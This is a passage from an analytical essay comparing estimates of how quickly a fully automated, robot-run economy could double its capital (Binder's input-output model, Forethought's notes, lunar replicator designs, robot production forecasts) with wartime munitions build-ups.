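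For many industries, the calculation uses matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let x be the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. Matrix A shows how much of every product each industry uses up per unit of output, such as steel per machine. Matrix B shows the stock of each capital good the industry needs, and D the yearly replacement of what wears out. If people consume nothing,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

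Output must cover materials, replacements and additions to capital. In ordinary cases, only one mix x, apart from its overall scale, lets every industry grow at the same rate with no output left over. The corresponding value of g is the von Neumann growth rate.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applies this method to the American economy in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He takes matrix A from the government's 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and matrix B from official estimates of each industry's equipment and buildings. He adds highways, water systems and public power plants, which raise the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

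Binder assumes that machines do all the work, that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods, and that the economy has no external trade and reinvests everything. If labour is free and plants run as they do now, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, so the doubling time is 1.1 years. By comparison, the American stock of machine tools took six or seven years to double during the war.

He then adds costs one at a time. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

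| Growth rate per year | Plants run as now | Emergency running, day and night | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With doubled mining costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time, all included | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

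The middle column allows for maintenance and tool changes, and the last assumes no stoppages. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. The results don't seem specific to the United States. Coarser tables for 18 rich countries give free-labour rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose capital or output figures Binder considers unreliable.

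The cost of robots and computing slows growth very little. If its work is worth $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot body working around the clock produces about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Binder uses a published estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and finds that one $425,000 server could replace more than 100 workers. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at present running hours drops from 0.56 to 0.33. But the plausible range for the brain estimate covers four orders of magnitude, so its upper end may well be more than ten times the figure Binder uses.

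The allowance for mining and energy looks too small, mainly because of energy. Binder expects poorer ores to double or triple the capital needed to mine copper and nickel, but this would barely affect growth. Replacing fossil fuels entirely has a larger effect. At the costs projected for 2030, it lowers his estimate of growth under emergency running from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, although that row is meant to cover the move away from fossil fuels. In his later article, Binder puts the doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels closer to two years than to one.

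### Construction lags

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. A year's delay makes little difference in an economy that takes decades to double, but it sets an economy that doubles every year back by a whole doubling.

The one-good economy shows how this works. Suppose it reinvests everything, nothing wears out, and new capital starts work τ years after the economy produces it. The capital that enters service today then comes from the output of τ years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). The growth rate has to satisfy

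g = (1/v) × e^(−gτ).

If 1/v is 0.8, growth is 0.8 with no lag, 0.59 with a six-month lag and 0.38 with a two-year lag. Doubling the productivity of the machines, so that 1/v is 1.6, would double growth if there were no lag. With the two-year lag, growth rises only from 0.38 to 0.54, because new factories still take two years to build.

Binder gives structures and equipment separate lags because each makes up about half of the capital in the fastest-growing mix. The table uses lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives one to two years as the typical construction time, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. With an average lag of two years for structures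 and none for equipment, growth under emergency running would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, before any allowance for mining costs.

Production can be delayed even after the building is finished, as it was at the Mesquite shell plant, where the machinery failed. Robots might get new machinery working faster than people do, but if many plants had this problem, the lags in the table would be too short.

### What people consume

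The last row of the table lets people consume part of what the economy makes. Binder uses a standard formula from economics for how much a society would choose to save,

growth = (r − ρ)/η,

where r is the growth rate if the economy reinvests everything. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Values of 0.10 for ρ and 1.5 for η roughly reproduce his results.

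In a simpler case that Binder gives, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. He thinks even half may be too low, because countries and companies would have to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. The Second World War does not fit this argument well, because the American government cut back investment once it had enough arms plants. A country that expected to fight soon might do the same.

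### From today's economy to the fastest mix

Today's economy is far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output and would make up 17.1 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. The transition phase is the time the economy needs to make this shift.

Binder models the transition phase with 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and where new capital goes, and has to keep consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals output doubles within months, but electricity output takes years to double. Because every industry needs energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives years from the start, excluding construction lags.

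| Utilities output | Free labour, plants run as now | Robots and computing at cost, plants run as now | Robots and computing at cost, emergency running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The third doubling takes between 1.1 and 1.5 years, close to the steady doubling time for each case. By then the economy has nearly reached the mix that grows fastest.

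The early surge in machinery resembles the wartime surge in arms. Machinery's rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output is about four doublings, and the corresponding rise in metals is about three and a half. Both could happen even if the economy as a whole did not grow, because the planner sends new machines and buildings to machine makers and steelmakers instead of to shops, offices and other consumer industries, much as American builders put up bomber plants instead of houses. A forecaster who mistook machinery's doubling time in the first few months for that of productive capital would repeat the error of extrapolating from munitions output in 1942.

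Unlike most of the extra munitions, though, the extra machinery builds more capital. The burst ends when machinery reaches its new share, but the whole economy then grows faster than before.

Utilities cannot grow in this way because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves the planner less room to raise their share, and because power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output.

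Binder finds that converting existing buildings and machines, as the carmakers did, would save the planner a few months at most. The test lets the planner demolish capital in any industry and recover part of its value for use elsewhere, and the saving stays this small even if that part is unrealistically large. Most existing capital is already used to make things that people consume, and much of what a fast-growing economy would not need is housing, which cannot be turned into steel mills.

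This result depends heavily on keeping consumption at its present level. Wartime governments cut it, and the American ban on new cars freed most of the car industry for arms work. Binder reports that letting households delay buying durable goods makes almost no difference in his model, but he does not examine cuts as large as those made in wartime. Such cuts would probably shorten the transition phase but would not change the steady growth rate at the end of it.

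Construction lags have a larger effect. If structures take half a year to build and equipment takes about a month, the first doubling of utilities under emergency running takes about four years instead of 2.4. If everything takes half a year to build and the economy also saves no more than half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain, because the capital-goods industries cannot expand any faster.

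All these times start from the day machines can do every job. Binder acknowledges that investors may hesitate at first and that early automated construction may be slow. But companies may already have built many robots, and much of the plant to make them, by then.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also puts the doubling time at about a year, using two much shorter methods. It assumes today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it.

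The first method compares the value manufacturers add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note says billions, apparently by mistake). At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have. Davidson and Hadshar judge that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor of two to four. They therefore estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

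The two-year starting point leaves out compounding. If new capital were put to use immediately, the stock would double in about 17 months, before allowing for wear. But the method also leaves out the mines, power stations and building firms that manufacturers depend on, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder's tables include all of these, so his estimate is more reliable.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. They estimate that a $100,000 robot could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn its cost in five months. But at that speed, builders would have to finish new factories in weeks, and each factory would have to pay for itself within months instead of about ten years. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one. The method values the robots'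 work at today's wages, which would probably fall if robots became plentiful, and Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. The note's conclusion also varies slightly, from "on the order of a year" to a few years. As further support, the note mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Those are single products made with parts and machinery from the rest of the economy, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast the whole capital stock could double.

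### Replicator designs

Engineers have also approached the question by designing a factory that could copy itself. The best-known design came from a 1980 NASA summer study. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories from local materials. Robots would pave the ground and dig up soil, and other parts of the factory would extract elements from it, make components and assemble them.

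The design's one-year replication time is not independent evidence for Binder's figure, because the designers chose one year as a trial value and then estimated the mass and power a factory would need to achieve it.

Even with a fixed replication time, the doubling time depends on how the factories share the work. If each factory builds its own copy alone, the number doubles every year. If all of them work together on one copy at a time, the second factory takes a year, the third half a year and the fourth a third of a year. Because each new factory starts helping as soon as it is finished, the number doubles about every eight months after the first few copies. Working together shortens the doubling time because less equipment sits half-finished, even though each factory works at the same speed. An ordinary economy would gain in the same way from shorter construction lags.

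Another lunar plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), begins with equipment that cannot copy itself completely. People on Earth operate it by remote control, and it gradually makes more of its own parts. The plan lands 12 tonnes over about 20 years and ends with between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment. If all 12 tonnes were there from the start, the average doubling time would be 5.4 years for the 156-tonne outcome and 1.7 years for the 40,000-tonne outcome. This wide range shows how little anyone knows about how fast such a system would grow before building one.

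### Closure

A replicator's ability to double on its own depends on its closure, the fraction of its parts, materials and energy that it makes for itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, also requires closure of information, meaning the system can control every step of its own construction. The survey treats American industry as proof that full closure of materials and energy is possible, but gives no such proof for a 100-ton factory.

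Incomplete closure can still be useful. If a system makes a fraction C of each copy (its closure) and imports the rest, every tonne of imports yields 1/(1 − C) tonnes of new equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that at 90 per cent closure, each tonne of imports yields ten tonnes of equipment.

A factory's growth rate depends on how fast parts are delivered as well as on the multiplier. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can double every year with 90 per cent closure, and rockets bring 10 tonnes of parts a year. In the first year it uses all 10 tonnes and grows to 200 tonnes. To double again in the second year it would need 20 tonnes of parts, but it gets only 10, so it grows to 300 tonnes, and then to 400 the year after. The first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. The claimed doubling time of one year holds only if deliveries also double every year.

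The same applies on Earth. Ukraine's drone workshops could expand quickly because foreign factories already made their motors, just as the engineering works in the earlier example could double in under five months if their steel was free. A robot factory that buys its chips and bearings can maintain its doubling time only while its suppliers keep up with its demand.

Achieving the last few per cent of closure can greatly increase the amount of raw material a factory must process. The designers of the lunar factory calculated that processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of new equipment would supply more than 90 per cent of the materials by weight. Full closure would take 45 kilograms, because some of the necessary elements are rare in lunar soil, or almost 3,000 if the equipment had the same composition as the goods American industry uses. The designers suggested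 that it might be cheaper to ship the last 5 or 10 per cent of the materials from Earth.

Binder avoids the problem by assuming a closed economy, in which the United States makes all its own inputs at the costs in the tables. The country would first have to build industries for the products it now mainly imports, which would lengthen the transition phase.

### Objections to the growth estimates

A commenter who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the von Neumann growth rate is a maximum, not a prediction of what investors or governments will do. Other objections concern the maximum itself.

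The tables measure everything in dollars, while factories need particular things. Using prices does not by itself distort the growth rate. If the price of steel doubles in the two-industry example, the steel in each machine is worth twice as much, but so is the steel that a mill makes with the same machines. The two changes cancel and growth is still 0.57.

The error comes from combining different products in one industry. Binder replies that the tables are detailed enough to follow the physical quantities closely. His own results suggest the error is moderate, since the American growth rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. But even the 398-industry version takes its capital figures from only about 70 broader groups, and it could easily miss a scarce product, such as the thread grinders whose shortage delayed arms production during the war.

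The calculation also fixes how much of each input an industry uses. Binder considers this cautious, because companies chose their present methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. With free robots, they could return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. He finds that the growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947 as American industry shifted towards using more capital. His faster estimate, a doubling time of four to eight months, relies partly on reversing that shift.

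Changing methods can also lower productivity, however, as seems to have happened in American manufacturing during the war, when companies had to switch products quickly. The fixed-methods case is not entirely cautious, since nobody has yet run a steel mill or a building site with robots in every job. A robot that needs twice as much floor space or breaks twice as many parts would raise v.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (a think tank), objects that models like these require output to double whenever capital doubles. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually slows to a halt unless technology improves.

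This is correct, but the slowdown could take a long time to matter. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 per cent. If resources are fixed and their share stays at 5 per cent, output is proportional to capital to the power of 0.95, and output per unit of capital falls by about 3.4 per cent with every doubling. After ten doublings, when the capital stock is about a thousand times larger, each unit still produces 71 per cent of what it did at the start. Trammell and Korinek say that a resource with no good substitute would be a much harder limit, though they don't expect one to constrain growth in the foreseeable future.

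Some tasks may also resist automation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes production bottlenecks among nine arguments against explosive growth. Binder answers that people who lose their other work could do the remaining tasks. If humans still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and he expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then.

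Twenty-fold growth is 4.3 doublings, slightly fewer than American munitions output achieved between 1940 and 1944. All of this growth depends on moving people from one job to another. If humans have to do one task in four, only two doublings are possible. The war share of national output had the same kind of limit. Binder's answer also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If that work needs skills that take years to learn, growth would slow well before everyone had moved.

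## Wartime growth rates in forecasts of robot production

Forecasters estimating how quickly the world could make robots often begin with the Second World War, when countries moved whole industries to new products within a few years. Most use the war only for the early stage, in which people convert existing factories and build the first large batches of robots. They then use other evidence to estimate how fast robots and factories could reproduce themselves. Readers can easily miss the shift from one stage to the other, because forecasts for both give similar-sounding results, such as a doubling every few months or a billion robots in five years.

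### A billion robots a year from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd estimated how many robots the world's car industry could make if it stopped making cars. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes research on AI. He uses the wartime switch from cars to planes and tanks as a precedent, and assumes that robots can do most physical jobs, which today's robots cannot.

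Todd bases his estimate on weight. The industry makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing 1,500 kilograms, for a total of 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight of machinery would be 1.69 billion robots. Todd assumes that converted plants would produce only half that number, or 844 million, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the industry could perhaps reach that output in under five years.

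A kilogram of robot takes far more work to make than a kilogram of car, and prices are a rough measure of the difference. Todd puts the cost of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 when the world makes 10,000 a year, and assumes that it falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who made a similar estimate by weight on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, puts the car industry's revenue at over $2 trillion a year. If buyers spent $2 trillion a year on robots instead, the 20 per cent rate implies they would get about 740 million at $2,700 each, which is consistent with Todd's estimate. But Todd notes that the rate in other industries ranges from 5 to 40 per cent. At 10 per cent, $2 trillion would buy only about 80 million robots.

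An estimate based on floor space also gives about 80 million. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, against about 0.1 cars. A plant that makes ten cars could therefore make nine robots, but Todd's estimate requires it to make 94. Their figure is uncertain because it assumes that one American factory will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year, and that factory currently makes between 150 and 500. Longer production runs could also yield more robots from the same space. Still, Todd's estimate could easily be ten times too high.

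Parts are also a problem. A motor spins fast with little force, so a robot's joints need reducers, precise sets of gears that trade speed for force. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers. Todd's 844 million robots would need about 5 billion of them a year, and the world makes about 3 million. Carmakers cut gears in large numbers and could probably learn to make reducers, but they would first need a lot of new machinery. Todd also mentions a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production.

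Todd accepts some of these objections. When a commenter suggested that robot materials need about twice as much processing as car materials, he agreed that he should have included a factor of two. He also says that without converted car plants the build-up would probably take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes nearly 17 doublings, or nearly 17 years at one doubling a year, a rate Tesla has often reached.

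The figure of a billion robots a year does not cover growth after that point. Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years. If production stayed at 844 million a year, the world's stock would level off at about 2.5 billion robots, because every new robot would then replace a worn-out one. Todd says further growth would require building new factories, which could take significantly longer than converting old ones.

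### Tenfold growth a year

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, discussed the estimate in an online thread, *Once robots can do physical jobs*. He looked up some wartime data and wrote that combat aircraft production seemed to have grown tenfold in one or two years early on, then slowed to about a doubling a year. From this he guessed that humanoid robot production might grow about tenfold a year "for a couple years", and suggested it could go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. He called these wild guesses and assumed a country that treats robots as the key to winning a war.

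The aircraft record, as he describes it, doesn't support the five-year figure. If production grew tenfold over one or two years and then doubled yearly, it would rise from 10,000 to between 0.8 and 1.6 million after five years. If it grew tenfold in each of the first two years before slowing to yearly doubling, it would reach 8 million after five years and wouldn't reach a billion until the twelfth. Reaching a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Todd replied that the wartime economies "didn't quite achieve that".

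American tank output came closest to the growth that Kokotajlo's figure requires, 100,000-fold in five years. Tank output rose twelvefold from 1940 to 1941, but from only 331 tanks, then sixfold the next year and 1.2-fold the year after. Munitions output as a whole grew 28-fold in four years.

Robots have more room to grow by conversion than munitions had. Munitions made up 2 or 3 per cent of American output in 1940, which left room for about five doublings before the share reached its ceiling. Ten thousand robots at $100,000 each are worth $1 billion, one two-thousandth of the car industry's revenue, which leaves room for 11 doublings within that industry. Falling costs would leave room for more. A few years of tenfold growth from this small base are therefore possible in principle, but they would be little evidence of how production grows once it is large.

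The last year would be the hardest. By Todd's arithmetic, going from 100 million robots to a billion would mean going from using an eighth of the world's car industry to slightly more than all of it in twelve months, leaving nothing to convert in the sixth year. American carmakers took roughly two years to go from 8 to 95 per cent defence work, and did so only after their government had banned the sale of new cars.

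Kokotajlo also considers a world in which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, directs the work. He guesses that it could refit existing plants to make a million robots a year within six months, and that production would reach a billion a year about a year after such AI arrives. The first step alone implies a doubling every four weeks. For this forecast he relies on differences between companies instead of the war. SpaceX seems to him to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so he concludes that better management could speed up work considerably despite the usual bottlenecks. This is reasonable up to a point, but Blue Origin's delays may have little to do with how fast factories can install equipment such as gear-cutting machines.

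### Demand shocks and robot forecasts

Denain and Rivière's study for the research institute Epoch AI makes the most systematic use of the wartime record. They collect cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly jumped and compare the factor by which its yearly output grew before and after the jump. The doubling times in the table follow from those factors.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Factor after ÷ factor before |
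|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | no growth | 5 months | 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months | 1.2 |
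| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The planes, tanks and shells fall in this range, while rubber is far above it and drones are slightly below. Denain and Rivière apply this multiplier to current trends in robot production. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every 6 months, and 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots), with output doubling every 10 months. Production of older types is growing more slowly, doubling every 42 months for wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners), every 33 months for drones and every 98 months for robotic arms. They expect a shock to shorten doubling times to 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the older types.

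They don't apply it directly to the current humanoid trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. In their worked example, humanoid growth slows to a doubling every 9 months by the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 a year. A three-year demand shock follows. By the end of 2030, output reaches 10 to 30 million humanoids and 15 to 60 million quadrupeds a year. Drones and wheeled robots could reach 150 to 600 million a year.

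The averages in the table don't show how quickly growth slowed. The factor of 4.47 for American tanks matches the average for 1940 to 1943, when yearly growth fell from twelvefold to 1.2-fold. Denain and Rivière write that producers can sustain the faster rates for years while demand lasts. American tank makers did not sustain them, partly because the army cut its orders. Applying the average for three years may still give roughly the right total, but would put too much of the growth near the end.

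The results also depend on how the wartime shock is applied. Multiplying the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 adds 0.5 to 1.1 doublings a year, however fast the product was growing before. One could instead multiply the growth rate itself, which rose 1.6-fold for American tanks, 2.3-fold for Soviet tanks and 4.6-fold for American fighters. Output of robotic arms would then double every 21 to 62 months, much more slowly than in the published forecast, and output of quadrupeds would double every two to six months, somewhat faster than forecast. Three wartime cases are too few to show which method is better, and the choice matters most for the slowest-growing types of robot.

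Denain and Rivière treat these forecasts as a first pass and then examine what would limit production. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. Western firms could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, refitted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion seems to offer less in China, where firms can build a new factory just as quickly.

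Reducers are the tightest limit on robot production. If robot makers bought the world's entire present output of reducers, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 750,000 quadrupeds. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres but don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock. If most of this growth came in the three years after the shock, reducer output would double every 7 to 11 months. American machine-tool output doubled about every 15 months at the start of the war, so the upper end of the forecast looks ambitious.

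With these limits included, they regard 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 as clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million as plausible. Making more than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million, and they think drone makers could reach 100 to 200 million without hitting hard limits. Wartime growth rates alone gave higher figures for humanoids and quadrupeds, mainly because they leave out the time needed for new factories and reducers, which would take up much of the first year.

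They largely set aside robots that help build robots, and assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They therefore use wartime surges in yearly output to forecast yearly robot output, and draw no conclusion about how fast productive capital could reproduce itself. Leaving out robot labour probably makes the forecast only slightly less accurate over three years. They estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. At the same ratio, making a billion robots a year would take 4 to 12 million people in the robot factories alone, and they could be hard to find.

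### AI 2027 and Shulman's interviews

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, three months after Todd's post. In it, superintelligent AI systems take over industrial planning in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The scenario compares this build-up to the Second World War, when countries converted car plants to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials. In a note, AI 2027 puts the assumed speed at about five times that of the wartime build-up, with great uncertainty.

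A fivefold speedup may be less extreme than it sounds for conversion alone. American carmakers took two years to convert, but they needed no more than about five months, a fifth of that time, once they had stopped making cars. Planners who started without hesitation could therefore save a lot of time, but shortening the wait for machine tools would be harder.

The scenario uses other evidence to estimate how fast the robot economy could double once it is running. It starts with a modern car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The example in a note is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant itself probably weighs under a million tons, based on scaling up from the floor area and weight of the Empire State Building. From this and the faster reproduction of plants and insects, the scenario estimates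 a doubling time of about a year for a self-sufficient robot economy, and later perhaps much less.

The weight comparison understates the doubling time because it leaves out the mines, steelworks and parts makers that supply the Shanghai plant. Counting only Ukraine's drone workshops would cause the same error. Binder includes the suppliers and also arrives at about a year, so the conclusion is better supported than the weight comparison alone would make it.

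AI 2027 distinguishes the robot economy's own growth from the early help it gets from outside. In its forecast, the robot economy at first more than doubles each year because it buys from the human economy and takes over old equipment. According to a note, this effect fades as the robot economy outgrows what people can supply.

Shulman made much the same argument earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. American industry converted to war production without superhuman management, and he cited this as a reason to expect that carmakers could switch to making robots. He said their present output is equivalent by weight to a billion human-sized robots a year. An industry ten times as large could make 10 billion a year and would still be only about a third the size of the present economy.

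He then estimates, without using the war, how long computers, robots and factories would take to produce an equal quantity of themselves. Like Davidson and Hadshar after him, he starts from how soon a robot earns back its cost, then allows for factories having to pay for themselves much faster than they do now. He thinks this could raise the capital cost of each robot roughly tenfold, but expects larger production runs, better designs and the end of labour costs to offset this increase, leaving a doubling time of less than a year. The wartime precedent supports only the first part of his case, and this doubling time depends on the savings being as large as he expects.

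In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman answers the objection that construction could never speed up a hundredfold or more. He says that people already build a certain number of power stations for a given number of inhabitants, and that a larger population of robots could build correspondingly more. His argument concerns capital that supplies its own labour, which no wartime economy had.

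### Directing human workers

People would do most of the physical work at first, and AI might make them much more productive. Forethought's note describes workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones while an AI system watches and tells them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the possible gain in physical output from three sources.

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
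| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More people in manual work | about 2 times |
| All three together | about 10 times |

The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The extra manual workers would come from office jobs that AI had taken over. Strictly, the three factors multiply to 12.

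A tenfold increase looks optimistic. Good firms are good partly because they hire good workers, so multiplying the gains from workers and firms counts some of the same improvement twice. New workers also need tools and space. Field gives labour a weight of 0.7 in manufacturing, which implies that doubling the workforce of an existing plant raises its output by only about 60 per cent.

A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings. If it were spread over three years, output would double every eleven months, close to the American average for munitions. The growth would then stop, because everyone would already be working as well as the AI could make them.

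The gain could still speed up the growth of capital for a while. In the earlier example of a one-good economy, capital grew at 4 per cent a year when people reinvested 20 per cent of output. If AI guidance helped people get ten times as much from each machine, capital would grow at 94 per cent a year and double in about nine months. But the number of people would stay the same, so each would have to run more and more machines. With the same weight for labour, output per machine drops by 38 per cent each time the number of machines doubles, so the tenfold gain is gone after slightly fewer than five doublings. After that, growth continues at close to that pace only if robots have taken over the work.

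Shulman also describes idle human labor as a temporary resource for building the first waves of robots. He thinks AI guidance could raise the output of workers in poor countries five- to tenfold, not counting the time needed to build tools for them. Both versions depend on people accepting constant instruction from a machine, which many might refuse.

### Mistaking a surge for reproduction

Suppose carmakers converted their factories and made a billion robots a year within five years. The yearly output of robots would have doubled every 3.6 months, but the world would have roughly the same factories as before. Doubling output again would require a second car industry. At Denain and Rivière's figure for cars per square foot, that means about 900 million square feet of new factory floor, nearly six times what the American aircraft industry added during the war. It would also require new suppliers,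 mines and power stations. The growth of the first five years would not show that anyone could build all this in 3.6 months.

A comment in *Once robots can do physical jobs* also forecasts a billion robots. The commenter argues that small machines work faster than large ones, calculates that a small self-reproducing robot could double in five weeks, and expects to reach the billion in about five years. This would be a stock built by the robots themselves, which could keep doubling while materials and energy lasted. Todd's billion is a yearly output that people reach by converting car plants, so neither forecast would be evidence for the other, even if both came true.

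American business capital grew by only about a fifth between 1940 and 1945, which doesn't rule out capital doubling in a year. The war economy couldn't manufacture workers, and the government let machine-tool output fall once it had enough arms plants. Neither limit need apply to an economy that builds robots and keeps reinvesting.

Capital that reproduces itself could also grow more slowly than a wartime surge at first and still overtake it. Capital that doubled every year would take almost five years to grow 28-fold, which American munitions output did in four. After ten years it would have grown a thousandfold, whereas munitions output had almost stopped growing by 1944. Forethought expects robot growth to speed up. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from cost trends in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. This is a guess,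 because they have no reliable cost data for robots.

### The case for the benchmark

The wartime record is still useful for forecasting the first few years, because an early expansion of robot production would also rely on existing factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to first reallocate their existing capital to robots, and think robot technology will have improved a lot by the time new factories are needed. The war is also good evidence of how fast builders can work under pressure. The Detroit Tank Arsenal was built in about seven months, roughly as fast as the quickest Chinese factories today, and government-owned war plant doubled every ten months on average while builders still had civilian work to give up. Models that use construction times from ordinary peacetime projects may therefore predict growth that is too slow.

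Wartime growth rates also include the effects of shortages and delays that arose as carmakers, toolmakers and metal producers all had to expand together. An estimate that adds up the time for each step can easily leave out a step.

It is less certain that today's governments would do the same. During the war, a single buyer, the government, paid for most of the new plant and could order carmakers to stop selling cars. Robot makers would have to outbid people who still wanted cars, and car prices would rise as plants switched. Todd replies that converting half the car plants would still produce half a billion robots a year. High profits could also replace government orders, though he concedes that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in wartime.

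Robots may be harder for a car plant to make than aircraft were, as one participant in the thread suspected. Kokotajlo answered that cars and robots both use batteries, motors, electronics and sensors, and that Tesla already makes both. Denain and Rivière's figures partly support both views, since most robot parts are plentiful but reducers are scarce. A commenter on Todd's post thought that the joints alone would take 20 years to move from laboratory to factory. That seems too pessimistic now that firms make thousands of humanoids a year, though few of them do useful work.

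*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a published conversation between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. Lee is also concerned with whether the robots would be useful. He expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype of a robot with human abilities and the first 100 million or billion cheap, repairable ones. He points to a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements six years ago and still aren't everywhere. A humanoid that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not pay for itself, however many the factory could build. Cotra thinks control software is the larger obstacle, and asks whether one should simply extrapolate once production of good robots doubles every year. Lee agrees that costs become predictable once manufacturing starts to scale up, but says that reliability does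 not.

His timeline still implies fast growth. Going from 10,000 robots to between 100 million and a billion takes 13 to 17 doublings, so the stock would have to double every 7 to 18 months for 10 to 20 years. American munitions output doubled that fast for only about three years.

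## What a like-for-like comparison requires

A wartime doubling time can be compared with one for self-reproducing capital only if both describe the same kind of quantity, measured in the same way. In practice, this requires meeting seven conditions.

### The conditions

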